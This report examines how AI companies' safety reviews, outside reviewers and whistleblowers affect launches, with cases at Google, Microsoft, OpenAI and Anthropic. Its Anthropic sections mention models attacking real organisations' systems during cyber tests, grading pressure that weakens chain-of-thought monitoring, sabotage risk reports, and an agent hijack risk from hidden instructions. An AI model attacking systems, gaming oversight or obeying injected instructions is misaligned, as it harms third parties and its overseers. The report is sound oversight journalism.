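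Disclosure also came too late to help anyone who used the chatbots in 2024 and 2025, but it can still put pressure on a company over future decisions. In August 2026 Meta agreed to settle a federal case that a group of states had brought over social media design rather than chatbots. The privacy organisation EPIC notes that the states relied heavily on internal research and communications obtained through discovery. The settlement, which still needed a court's approval, would limit users under 18 to two hours a day by default. Internal records may therefore help to change Meta's products years after employees wrote them.

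### The incentive to write less down

Meta's employees can see how courts use what they write internally. The New Mexico judgment cites an internal document from June 2019, which reported that 26 per cent of the accounts Meta recommended to "Groomers", adults who approach children to abuse them, belonged to teenagers. It also quotes a chat message from October 2020 in which an employee blamed one recommendation feature for 80 per cent of improper connections between adults and minors. A company needs measurements like these to fix a problem, but they also helped the state win a case that may cost Meta $942 million.

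A manager might conclude that staff should discuss such findings only in person, or that nobody should take the measurements. Jason Sattizahn, a former Meta researcher, alleges that something similar has already happened there, with company lawyers interfering in internal research on young people's safety, according to Briefly's *Meta balked at turning over AI chatbot records in lawsuit*. Meta argued that his testimony was not relevant to the New Mexico case.

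Nobody knows how many concerns go unwritten for this reason, because unwritten concerns are very hard to count. The harm to escalation is clearer, since an unrecorded warning is easily lost. Court disclosure could therefore make past decisions easier to examine but reduce staff's influence on future ones.

The 2024 messages are some evidence that the threat of disclosure does not silence everyone. Sinha still wrote the words "advisable or defensible" in January, the month after New Mexico sued Meta over child safety. Employees who object have a personal reason to do so in writing, because the message may later show that they were not to blame. Records can also help the company. Stone's best evidence that Zuckerberg had set limits was a message in the state's own filing.

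The person who rejects a warning has less to gain from writing than the person who raises it. Zuckerberg may simply have made these decisions in meetings, as busy executives do, and there is no evidence that he avoided writing them down. But if staff put their objections in writing and executives decide in conversation, the record will contain many warnings and few explanations. A company could correct this by requiring whoever rejects a safety recommendation to record the reason at the time. Lawyers would probably help draft many of those reasons with a future court in mind, which would make the reasons less candid. Even so, a brief note from March 2024 on why parents could not turn the chatbots off would have given Meta's staff something specific to challenge.

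## Launch reviews at Google and Microsoft

Several teams at Meta approved the company's chatbot rules without removing the passages on romance with children. Google and Microsoft have more formal launch reviews, in which specialists assess a planned release before somebody approves it. But in 2023, a director at Google whose reviewers had advised against releasing a chatbot allegedly removed their advice before executives saw it. In 2022, Microsoft began testing GPT-4 on the public without the approval of the board that was supposed to review it.

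### From submission to decision

A launch review starts when the team that built the system describes what it wants to release. At Microsoft, according to its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026*, employees do this by answering a few factual questions, and an automated process uses the answers to determine which requirements apply. Specialists look more closely at the riskier systems. They identify what could go wrong, ask for tests and judge whether the safeguards are good enough. The release may then go ahead, go ahead with conditions such as fewer users or stricter filters, or be refused.

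Reviewers depend heavily on what the team tells them at the start. A team that calls its release a trial, or plays down what the system can do, may get a lighter review or none. Microsoft has added quality checks on teams' answers, which should catch some of these cases.

Whoever summarises the finding for executives may keep the list of risks but leave out the recommendation. Almost every launch comes with a list of risks, so an executive needs the recommendation to see that this launch is worse than usual. An executive who reads the recommendation may still overrule it, and a team may drop the agreed conditions once the product is out.

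### The assessment of Bard

Google adopted its AI Principles in 2018 and began reviewing projects against them. These reviews could stop a project. Reuters reported in 2021 that, after weeks of internal discussion, Google's cloud business had turned down a financial firm that wanted to use AI to help decide whom to lend to. But refusing one customer's proposal cost Google far less than delaying its competitor to ChatGPT would have.

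Google opened its chatbot Bard to the public on 21 March 2023. *The New York Times* reported the following month that two members of Google's Responsible Innovation team had recommended against the release because they believed Bard made inaccurate and dangerous statements. The team's director, Jen Gennai, allegedly then edited their assessment to remove the recommendation and make the risks look less severe.

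Gennai gave a different account of the edits. She told the newspaper that she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added risks to the document. She also said that the reviewers were not supposed to advise on whether to go ahead, because Bard was an experiment. In a statement to Bloomberg, she said that the decision was not hers alone and that she had passed the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved a limited experimental launch with further training, stronger safeguards and disclaimers.

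The two accounts are compatible, since Gennai could have both lengthened the list of risks and removed the advice not to launch. Google has not published the document's version history, which would show what she changed.

Her argument about experiments has some merit, because a small trial is a reasonable way to learn about a system's faults. But people outside the company were going to use Bard, and a false statement about medicine is just as dangerous when it comes from an experiment. If calling Bard an experiment meant that reviewers could not advise against launching it, whoever chose that label had already largely decided to launch.

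Google said that it had released Bard as a limited experiment because of its internal debates. If so, the reviewers' concern affected the form of the launch, if not its date. A plan for a wider release, dated before the assessment, would support this. Google also had other reasons to be careful. In February, Bard had made a factual error in an advertisement, and the share price of Google's parent company, Alphabet, had fallen sharply.

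The executives may have known of the doubts anyway. Bloomberg reported that one employee wrote in an internal message that Bard was "worse than useless: please do not launch". A message like that is easier to dismiss than a formal recommendation from the staff responsible for reviewing the product.

Gennai left the director's role in late 2023, and *Wired* reported in January 2024 that Google had split up the review team and moved most of it into its trust and safety organisation. Google had already faced criticism over how it treated internal critics after the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru left in 2020.

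### Google DeepMind's reviews

At the start of 2026, Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, had two kinds of review for its Gemini models. In the first, staff outside the development team run what the company calls assurance evaluations. They withhold their test questions from the developers, who might otherwise train the model to pass, and report the results to an internal Responsibility and Safety Council before release. The council therefore has evidence that the developers do not control.

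The other review covers severe risks, such as a model helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks. It follows the Frontier Safety Framework, which Google DeepMind revised in September 2025. The framework sets "critical capability levels", and evaluators look for early signs that a model is approaching one. If a model reaches a level, staff must write a safety case, which is a documented argument that safeguards have made the risk acceptable. The company reviews the safety case before a public launch.

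These evaluations have affected safeguards. In August 2025 Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had enough knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to reach an early-warning threshold. Google released the model with extra precautions. There is no well-documented public case of either review stopping or delaying a Gemini release. Google did suspend Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people in February 2024, but only after users had publicised historically inaccurate images.

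Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, about three weeks before publishing its model card, a summary of the model's tests and limits. The company explained the delay by again calling a release "experimental", and said it had tested the model's safety internally. It may have done so, but outsiders could not check the reviewers' findings while people were already using the model.

### Microsoft's Sensitive Uses programme

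Since 2019, Microsoft has reviewed what it calls sensitive uses of AI. A system qualifies if its foreseeable use or misuse could affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause serious physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. Examples would include software that decides who gets health care first and cameras that might discourage people from gathering in public. Microsoft's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* explains that teams must notify the Office of Responsible AI, a central department, of such uses and take additional governance steps. A separate category of restricted uses has specific limits on development or deployment.

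The programme received more than 450 cases between July 2025 and June 2026, nearly a quarter of the just over 1,900 it has received since 2019. More than 30 per cent of the recent cases involved AI agents or similar systems, and nearly 30 per cent were systems built for particular customers. Microsoft also reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features in the same period.

Microsoft does not break these figures down into approvals, conditions and refusals. In 2023 the company said it had declined to build or deploy some AI applications, according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech*. Without a count, outsiders can't tell what share of cases it refuses.

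A low refusal rate could mean that reviewers approve almost anything, or that teams know the rules well enough not to submit ideas that would be refused. It also would not show the full effect of the reviews, because reviewers can change a launch without refusing it.

That effect is hard to see even in Microsoft's own examples. Copilot Cowork, an agent that can send emails and manage calendars, went through a Sensitive Uses review. One of the reviewers' concerns was that hidden instructions in documents or web pages could hijack the agent. Cowork now asks for approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the user has already given permission. Microsoft released it to a limited programme in March 2026 and more widely in June. The company does not say which of these precautions the product team would have taken without the review.

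The link between a finding and a change is clearer for MAI-Image-1, an image generator that Microsoft launched in autumn 2025. Testers noticed that it could include children in pictures when nobody had asked for them, for example in a scene of people on a trampoline. The team made the filter more sensitive and accepted that it would block some harmless images. The team found the fault in its own tests, so this is better evidence for testing than for independent review.

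The delay of Grok 4 in mid-2025 may be the best evidence that a review affected a launch at Microsoft. Testers were looking for weaknesses in the model, which was made by Elon Musk's company xAI, and a source described some early results as "very ugly". According to *Microsoft is cautiously onboarding Grok 4 following Hitler concerns*, Microsoft then prepared a private preview for a handful of customers, though it usually offers new OpenAI models to everyone at once. Grok was also in the news for offensive output at the time, so Microsoft might have held back even if its own tests had gone well.

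### The GPT-4 test in India

Microsoft and OpenAI also had a joint Deployment Safety Board for the most powerful models. In a 2023 policy document, Microsoft said the companies had agreed on capability thresholds. A model that met one needed review before its first release or its use in either company's products. Microsoft dated the board's processes to 2021 and gave GPT-4 as an example of a model that had gone through them.

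In 2022, however, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in India, through its Bing search engine, without the safety board's approval. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, made this public in June 2024. He said in a *New York Times* report, carried by the NZ Herald, that he had been told the board learned of the test from reports of Bing behaving strangely towards users. The board then did nothing to stop a wider release.

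Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, at first denied that the tests in India had used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He added that Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a predecessor of the safety board had approved it. Microsoft later confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*.

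Microsoft had also given the impression that GPT-4 was not involved. In early 2023, it told Semafor that it had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, "based on earlier models". This statement could be accurate and still leave out the later test.

More details emerged in April 2026, when *The New Yorker* published an investigation of OpenAI. According to Madhyamam's summary, OpenAI advised against the test and Microsoft went ahead anyway. If so, someone at OpenAI knew in advance, although the safety board reportedly did not. thezvi's *OpenAI #16* quotes a passage on how Tasha McCauley, then on OpenAI's board of directors, learned of the test. An employee took her aside as she left a meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had not mentioned it during many hours of briefing.

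McCauley therefore heard by chance about a breach of the company's main safety procedure, although she and the other directors could dismiss Altman.

Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety employee, testified about the test in *Musk v. Altman* in May 2026. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that she did not think the model had posed a huge risk, but wanted the company to "set strong precedents" before the technology became more powerful. Her view is fair, because skipping one review of a fairly safe model does little harm by itself but teaches staff that the review is optional.

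At the same trial, Musk's lawyer contended that OpenAI had later skipped a safety review of another model, GPT-4 Turbo, and that Altman had falsely told others the model did not need one. Piedmont Exedra reports that a nonprofit governance expert hired by Musk's side, asked to assume this was true, said a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe.

The Indian test also gave Microsoft evidence it could have used. Some early testers complained about the chatbot, and Semafor found that Microsoft's staff had apparently missed some of the cases. OpenAI warned Microsoft about "inaccurate or bizarre" answers before Bing Chat launched in February 2023, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat’s unhinged responses*. Microsoft launched it anyway. Within days users were publishing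 disturbing conversations, and the company limited the length of chats. According to Shaw, this launch had been reviewed, so submitting a model for approval did not guarantee that anyone would act on the test results.

The joint board does not appear in the release chapter of Microsoft's 2026 report, which describes only the company's own reviews.

### The Israeli military unit

In September 2025 Microsoft withdrew services from a customer after a review of a system already in use. Microsoft's published case counts do not include outcomes of this kind. Employees had protested since 2024 against the company's work for the Israeli military, and in April 2025 two of them interrupted its fiftieth-anniversary event.

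On 15 May, Microsoft (2025) published the result of a first review, carried out internally and with an outside firm. It had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used Microsoft's Azure cloud service or AI to target or harm people in Gaza. It acknowledged that it could not see what customers did with its software on their own servers.

On 6 August *The Guardian* reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Azure to store recordings of phone calls collected through mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft's terms of service prohibit this use. On 15 August the company announced a second review, by the law firm Covington & Burling with technical help from a consultancy.

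The decision came on 25 September, while that review was still under way. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president and vice chair, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had "ceased and disabled a set of services" to a unit of the defence ministry (Smith, 2025). The disabled services included cloud storage and AI, according to an extract from *The Guardian* published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

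The reviewers used Microsoft's own business records, which CTech lists as corporate records, financial statements, contracts and internal correspondence. They did not open the unit's files, because Microsoft had promised its customers privacy. The business records supported parts of the newspaper's story, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services.

Billing records were useful here because a cloud company has to know how much storage a customer uses, and where, to charge for it, but they could not show what was in the files. AP's *Microsoft reduces Israel's access to cloud and AI products* (2025) said the review had determined that the products were helping to carry out mass surveillance. Smith made a narrower claim, writing only that the evidence supported "elements" of the reporting.

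Microsoft also had to reconstruct events from secondary records in a security case. Outside researchers found that attackers could use Copilot, its AI assistant, to open files without the standard audit log recording it. A company with only that log could not have checked whether anyone had exploited the fault. Investigators searched more than 90 million entries in a separate logging system and found no evidence that anyone had.

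Reviewers did not raise the alarm in the first review, although some of the storage records probably existed in May. One reason may be that they were asking whether the military had used Microsoft's products to harm people, which is hard to determine from invoices. By August, they had a named unit, a type of data and a location to look for. *The Guardian* also reported that executives were concerned about whether some staff in Israel had been fully open about what they knew during the first review. If those staff had not been, the finding that reached senior management was already incomplete.

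The newspaper's reporting was almost certainly the main cause of the decision. Microsoft set up the second review to examine the newspaper's allegations, and Smith's memo thanked *The Guardian* for information that Microsoft could not have obtained itself. The protests alone had not achieved this in more than a year, though they may have helped by keeping attention on the issue inside the company. The newspaper also drew on leaked Microsoft documents and on sources who worked there. As in the Tumbler Ridge account, what employees knew had more effect through the press than through internal channels.

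The decision also fell short of the protesters' demands. GeekWire reports that they had called on Microsoft to cut all ties with the Israeli military, but Smith said the company would keep providing cybersecurity services to Israel. The surveillance archive had probably gone by the time Microsoft disabled the services, because the unit had moved its data in early August, apparently intending to transfer it to Amazon's cloud.

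In November 2025 Microsoft opened an internal channel called Trusted Technology Review, where employees can report concerns about how the company develops or deploys its technology, anonymously if they wish. Smith also promised closer human rights checks before the company signs sensitive contracts. The 2026 transparency report mentions updates to the whistleblower policy to cover concerns about AI, but gives no figures on staff reports or their outcomes.

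### Did the finding arrive unchanged?

On either account, the senior leaders who approved Bard's launch did not see the assessment as the reviewers had written it, because Gennai agreed that she had edited it. They may have read a longer list of risks than the reviewers had written, but if the allegation is right, they did not read that the reviewers wanted to stop the launch. The safety board had made no finding about the test in India to pass on. The conclusion of Microsoft's first review of its work for the Israeli military reached the company's leaders and then the public, but it rested on incomplete information.

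Google's problem in 2023 would have been the easiest to fix. The director could have sent the executives the reviewers' original text with the corrections attached. Reviewers do make mistakes, and a director should be able to correct them, but this way the executives could have seen the disagreement and decided who was right. It would have taken no extra time and would have left a record of what the executives knew when they approved the launch.

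Preventing another India test is harder, because a review board can't object to a launch it hasn't heard about. That would take a technical barrier, such as a release system that stops engineers from deploying a model without a recorded approval. Microsoft has part of what is needed. Its *Our 2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) describes an internal tool that collects the documents for its reviews in one place. The company has not said whether the tool can block a release, or whether it keeps the reviewers' first draft.

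## Anthropic's risk reports and their reviewers

In early 2026 the research organisation METR reviewed two reports on AI risk by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. METR published two versions of each review, one on the report as Anthropic first sent it and one on a revised text. Readers can therefore see what changed after METR objected, which they cannot do with Google's assessment of Bard.

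Most of the changes were to wording. An earlier METR review had led Anthropic to correct a mistaken belief about its own training, but there is no public evidence that any of these reviews stopped or delayed a model.

### Who writes, reviews and decides

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months under its Responsible Scaling Policy, a published set of rules for severe risks, similar in purpose to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. In each report, employees describe how the models could contribute to a catastrophe, present the evidence and safeguards, and rate each risk. The August 2026 edition, which is 186 pages long according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), covers models acting harmfully on their own, AI speeding up AI research, and chemical and biological weapons.

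Anthropic staff who did not write the risk reports have checked them for weak arguments, and METR, an outside research organisation, has reviewed parts of them with access to unpublished material. Neither has the authority to stop a release. The 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy left final decisions on thresholds and releases to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and a Responsible Scaling Officer.

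The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold Anthropic to its public mission, can also request an outside review of a risk report. It had not done so for the August edition, according to *Anthropic Risk Report*, a close reading of the document by the AI writer Mowshowitz. METR's reviews of that edition were arranged by agreement with the company. The Trust also has limited power over Anthropic. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the company's October securities filing that the founders will largely run it through a special share, and that they and the employees together can overrule the Trust.

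According to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), METR takes no payment for its reviews and is funded by donations, though AI companies give it free access to their models. It also depends on being invited back. As late as October 2026, it published a review that Anthropic had the right to veto. Anthropic did not veto it, but a reviewer who knows that a company can suppress the whole review has a reason to be tactful.

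### The 2025 pilot

Anthropic first tried the arrangement in 2025, before its policy required it. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was a very low but not negligible risk of the company's models contributing to a catastrophe by acting on their own. The internal Alignment Stress-Testing team and METR reviewed several drafts, and both agreed with that rating.

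METR began work on 20 August and asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions. One concerned the written reasoning that chain-of-thought monitoring relies on. This reasoning is weaker evidence of what a model is doing if training rewards the model for reasoning that looks acceptable. Anthropic replied that its training had put negligible pressure of this kind on the reasoning. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) reports that when METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

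The most likely explanation is poor communication inside the company, since the people who answered METR evidently did not know how their colleagues had trained the model. The correction came directly after METR's question, and as far as is known, no newspaper or regulator was asking about the subject. This is therefore one of the clearest cases of a reviewer changing a company's position, though the position was a statement of fact in a report and no decision about a model depended on it.

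The effect on practice is harder to establish. Bowman and colleagues wrote that the drafting and the reviews led them to "substantially revise our threat models", their account of how a model could cause harm. They added that the work had "supported changes" to training that were intended to keep models' reasoning honest and readable. METR had recommended avoiding unnecessary pressure on that reasoning. The word "supported" suggests that Anthropic also had other reasons for the changes, and outsiders cannot separate those reasons from the influence of the drafting and reviews without a training plan from before August 2025.

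The changes also do not seem to have resolved the problem. According to Mowshowitz's summary of one disclosure in the August 2026 report, models' reasoning was exposed to grading pressure "quite a lot".

During the pilot, an earlier version of METR's review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the final version listed 3 and 9. Anthropic had dealt with at least 11 of the original 23, and probably more, because some of the remaining 12 were new. But Anthropic could resolve an issue by rewriting a sentence or providing existing evidence, so the lower count does not mean that the models became safer.

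METR also tried to check whether the company's answers were true. It got permission to interview employees who had not seen those answers, and Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal messaging system. METR had interviewed only one person by the time it published, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. It also asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the documents behind it. Anthropic said it had received no reports of its policy being broken in ways related to sabotage. One interview and the company's word are weak evidence, but few reviewers of AI systems ask about whistleblowing at all.

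### What the 2026 reviews changed

By February 2026 Anthropic had to judge whether its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, met the threshold for automating research and development. AI that does the work of AI researchers could produce more dangerous models faster than people can make them safe. Opus 4.6 did so well on most of the relevant tests that they no longer showed its limits. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, and reported that none believed the model met the threshold.

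The survey went less smoothly than that sentence implied. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, five of the 16 at first gave answers that pointed to a higher risk. Anthropic messaged those five directly to clarify what they meant. Four then gave a lower answer. The fifth never directly answered the question, and Anthropic counted that as a no.

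Anthropic said the five had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. That may be right, and the company had disclosed the five original answers in another document. METR saw no reason to think that anyone had pressed them hard, though it received only summaries of the conversations. The method was still biased, because asking only the people with worrying answers whether they are sure can only make the total more reassuring.

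The answer options also limited what the responses could show. Employees had to judge whether, with three months of modest improvements to its tools, Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher. The lowest answer they could choose was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent. If all 15 employees who answered had thought the chance was 40 per cent, Anthropic could still have reported that none of them thought the model met the threshold.

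METR concluded that the report did not adequately support its rating. Anthropic was then expected to acknowledge the missing answer and restore the word "modest" to its description of the question. METR dropped those two objections in its updated review but kept its overall verdict on the evidence. Its review had made the description of the survey more accurate without making the survey itself any stronger.

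METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. Its reasons included its own tests of the model and months of public use of Opus 4.6 without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. In a parallel review of a report on sabotage by the same model, METR wrote that it would have been less confident without several weeks of uneventful public use. Uneventful public use is reasonable evidence about Opus 4.6, but it exists only because Anthropic had already released the model, so nobody deciding whether to launch a model can use this kind of evidence.

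That timing is the main reason these reviews have not affected releases. The models in the pilot and in both February reports were on sale before METR finished. METR's review of the research section took from 6 March to 27 April, and a company that held back each model for seven weeks would give its competitors a large advantage. A quicker review, limited to the evidence for the threshold, might be practical. METR could have found its most serious objections from the survey questions and answers alone.

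The next outside review came later still. Anthropic published its risk report on 14 August, and Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on 20 October. They described their review as fairly lightweight and based it only on the company's internal version of the report. They made minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments but did not change any conclusions.

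Anthropic said it had no plans to release Model 2, a model in the August report that was somewhat more capable than its best public model. Its staff were using Model 2 heavily. Anthropic gave no sign that a review had led to the decision not to release it. Mowshowitz suggests that the company may have built the model for specialised internal work, or may have considered it too capable to release.

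### Eleven months without filters

The August report also disclosed a failure that earlier reviews had not uncovered. Anthropic uses filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that these filters did not run on the company's human-feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and judge their answers. The gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first released models with the filters, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges.

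The cause was a setting meant only for internal use, which turned off both the filters and the logging that would have sent suspicious conversations to a reviewer. Anthropic had an escalation path for misuse, but nothing from these platforms could enter it. An employee checking for alerts would have found none and might have taken that as a good sign.

METR had warned about this kind of reasoning in the pilot, advising Anthropic to put more effort into collecting and recording incidents if it wanted to use the absence of known incidents as evidence. The gap was then about five months old. But METR was not looking at biological weapons, and it did not review the sections on them in the February 2026 report. Anthropic later admitted that the report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface".

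The Next Web does not report who discovered the gap or how long it took Anthropic's leaders to learn of it. It also describes a second failure on the same platforms, found the same month. In April 2026, an outside tip led Anthropic to find that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an access key and were using models outside their assigned work. One of these models, Mythos Preview, was among the company's most capable and had been exposed without the biological filters for about two weeks.

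Anthropic contained that incident within 90 minutes of receiving the tip, but the access had already been open for several weeks. Given the dates, the investigation of the stolen key may also have exposed the missing filters, though The Next Web does not connect the two. If it did, Anthropic made both discoveries because of someone outside the company.

Anthropic still had the original transcripts, so it could search them afterwards. It used another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, to check everything people had typed during the eleven months. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk.

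| Origin of the flagged transcripts | Number flagged | Number staff are reported to have read |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 | None |
| Deliberate red-teaming | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everyone else | 62 | 62 |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had either a harmless or a harmful purpose. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased the danger to the public, partly because most of the conversations were short.

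The search is good evidence against widespread misuse but weaker evidence against a single careful offender, because it depends on Sonnet 5 having flagged that person's conversation. Misuse is especially hard to spot in the red-teaming transcripts, because red-teamers ask for dangerous information as part of their job. Anthropic wrote that someone with bad intentions could probably have got a red-teaming job with one of its suppliers.

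Reading 30 of those transcripts does little to rule this out. Suppose that 5 of the 378 came from someone with bad intentions, and that staff would have recognised any of the five on reading it. The chance that a random sample of 30 contains none of them is

(348/378) × (347/377) × (346/376) × (345/375) × (344/374) ≈ 0.66.

Staff would therefore have had about a two-in-three chance of missing all five. A company of Anthropic's size could have read the other 348 with modest effort, though a transcript shows what someone asked but not why.

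After learning of the gap, Anthropic closed it by extending the filters to the platforms. It also raised its rating of the risk from its models in February from very low to low, and wrote that the discovery increased the likelihood of "other, similar issues unknown to us". Both admissions were voluntary as far as outsiders can tell, and few companies correct a published safety rating. Extending the filters was a real change of practice, but it followed the discovery of a fault that the review process had not caught in February.

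### A contested rating and a rewritten threshold

In August, Anthropic raised a second rating, for the risk of models causing catastrophic harm by acting on their own in high-stakes settings. This rating also went from very low to low. The company said its arguments probably still supported a rating of very low, but recent incidents had made it less certain. Three of its models had attacked real organisations' systems during tests of the models' cybersecurity skills.

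Anthropic did not notice those attacks when they happened. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic found them in a large retrospective review prompted by the events at OpenAI, and that models had unintended internet access 141,006 times in that evaluation. The best explanation for the new rating is therefore that an accident at OpenAI led Anthropic to search records it already held.

The dispute over the rating became public through a review by Anthropic's own model, Mythos 5. Anthropic gave the model access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it to check the draft for omissions and misstatements. The review took 24 minutes. The Next Web quotes the review's finding that the decision to raise the rating was "genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides.

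The model's review also described one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports" and criticised Anthropic for removing an informative incident from the public version. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said two of them would have been worth addressing in more detail if it had had more time, but it published the report anyway and included the review. An AI system's opinion of its own developer deserves some suspicion, and Anthropic chose what the model could see. But the model could search far more of the internal record than METR's single interviewee could describe, and its report of a disagreement is specific enough for a human investigator to check.

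The August edition also loosened the threshold for biological and chemical weapons, from AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make novel weapons to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic reported that its models might significantly help such people but did not meet the new threshold. Based on that finding, the models would apparently have met the old one.

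The change can be defended, because "significantly help" is vague and a company might reasonably want to reserve its strictest measures for a more definite danger. But a threshold is useful because a company sets it before it knows which answer would be convenient, and Anthropic rewrote this one when its models were close to it or past it. Mowshowitz accepts that companies must sometimes relax their rules, but thinks they should need a much stronger reason when an event is about to trigger those rules.

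### The dispute over research speed

Anthropic had also rewritten its threshold for AI research. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the new version, in force from July 2026, which has two conditions. The first is that Anthropic observes its models' capabilities improving, or expects them to improve, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The second is that the increase is plausibly due to AI doing that research, rather than to more computing power or other resources.

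In the public August report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2", and that it was less confident about this than before. Anthropic was more doubtful in the private version, which METR could read. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low. But it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

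Brinsa also reports that METR used the private figures to calculate a factor of 1.97 for one leading indicator. If models used to gain 10 points a year on some scale, for example, the threshold would be 20 points and this indicator would give 19.7. No measurement of research progress is accurate enough to distinguish the two. "Not yet by a factor of 2" was defensible as a central estimate, but it gave readers the impression of a clear margin. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

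METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on 5 November. It agreed that the models covered by the August report posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

On the same day, METR published a broader assessment of Anthropic's research, with far better access than it had in earlier reviews. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, a small team spent 11 weeks examining employee surveys and data on computing power, staffing and the performance of released and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI.

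The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, which may not represent research as a whole. Outsiders can do little to narrow this range. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to withhold "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

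That reason is plausible, because a detailed account of how AI speeds up research would help competitors do the same. But withholding this material means the public has to trust METR's judgement in place of Anthropic's. METR could at least say that material was missing and list much of what it could not discuss.

Five days later, in an amended securities filing dated 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

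### Whether the review changed Anthropic's mind

The dates are consistent with METR's work having caused the announcement, but also with other explanations. Cotra notes that earlier in the week METR published its assessment, Anthropic had told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The assessment was published too late to have prompted that statement, but METR's private work could have, because Anthropic had provided data and interviews since August and must have read the assessment before 5 November in order to redact it.

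Anthropic was also close to reaching the same conclusion by itself. Its private report in August had called it plausible that the factor exceeded two, and three more months of progress might have settled the matter. The company was also preparing to sell shares to the public later in November. A company about to sell shares has strong legal reasons to disclose anything investors might consider important, and Anthropic's lawyers may have preferred to announce the threshold too early rather than too late.

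Anthropic based its decision on what it expected to happen, although METR had measured what was already happening. Cotra, who works at METR but did not contribute to the assessment, read the results as showing that the company had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic's policy allows either basis, and expectations are the more cautious one because they trigger the threshold sooner. Relying on them also let Anthropic declare the threshold met without conceding that its August statement had been wrong.

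METR's review therefore probably hastened the announcement or made it harder to delay, but the public record does not show that Anthropic would have decided differently without it. Internal drafts of the filing from September would help clarify this, especially if they predate METR's first findings.

As far as its published statements show, meeting the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to stop anything. In its February report, the company had said it would have to make its risk reports more comprehensive if it became less confident that Opus 4.6 could not automate research. The policy in force during the pilot had required an "affirmative case", a document identifying the main risks from misaligned models and explaining how the company had reduced them to an acceptable level. A requirement like this can delay a model if nobody can write a convincing case, but an employee of the company judges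 whether the case is convincing.

On 12 September, Amodei called on the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities" of its models. According to Mowshowitz, the October filing made clear that Anthropic would accept evaluators inside the company without waiting for its rivals, but would slow down only if the rest of the industry did too. This position is understandable for a company that expects to lose to its rivals if it pauses alone, but it means the threshold serves as a warning to the public and has little direct effect on Anthropic's own pace.

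### Staff doubts about unreleased models

Two weeks after the announcement, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *AI employees sound alarm* that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' most powerful unreleased models could be safely released. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the companies spoke to Axios. Some thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models entirely. Several feared that executives would put profit before safety.

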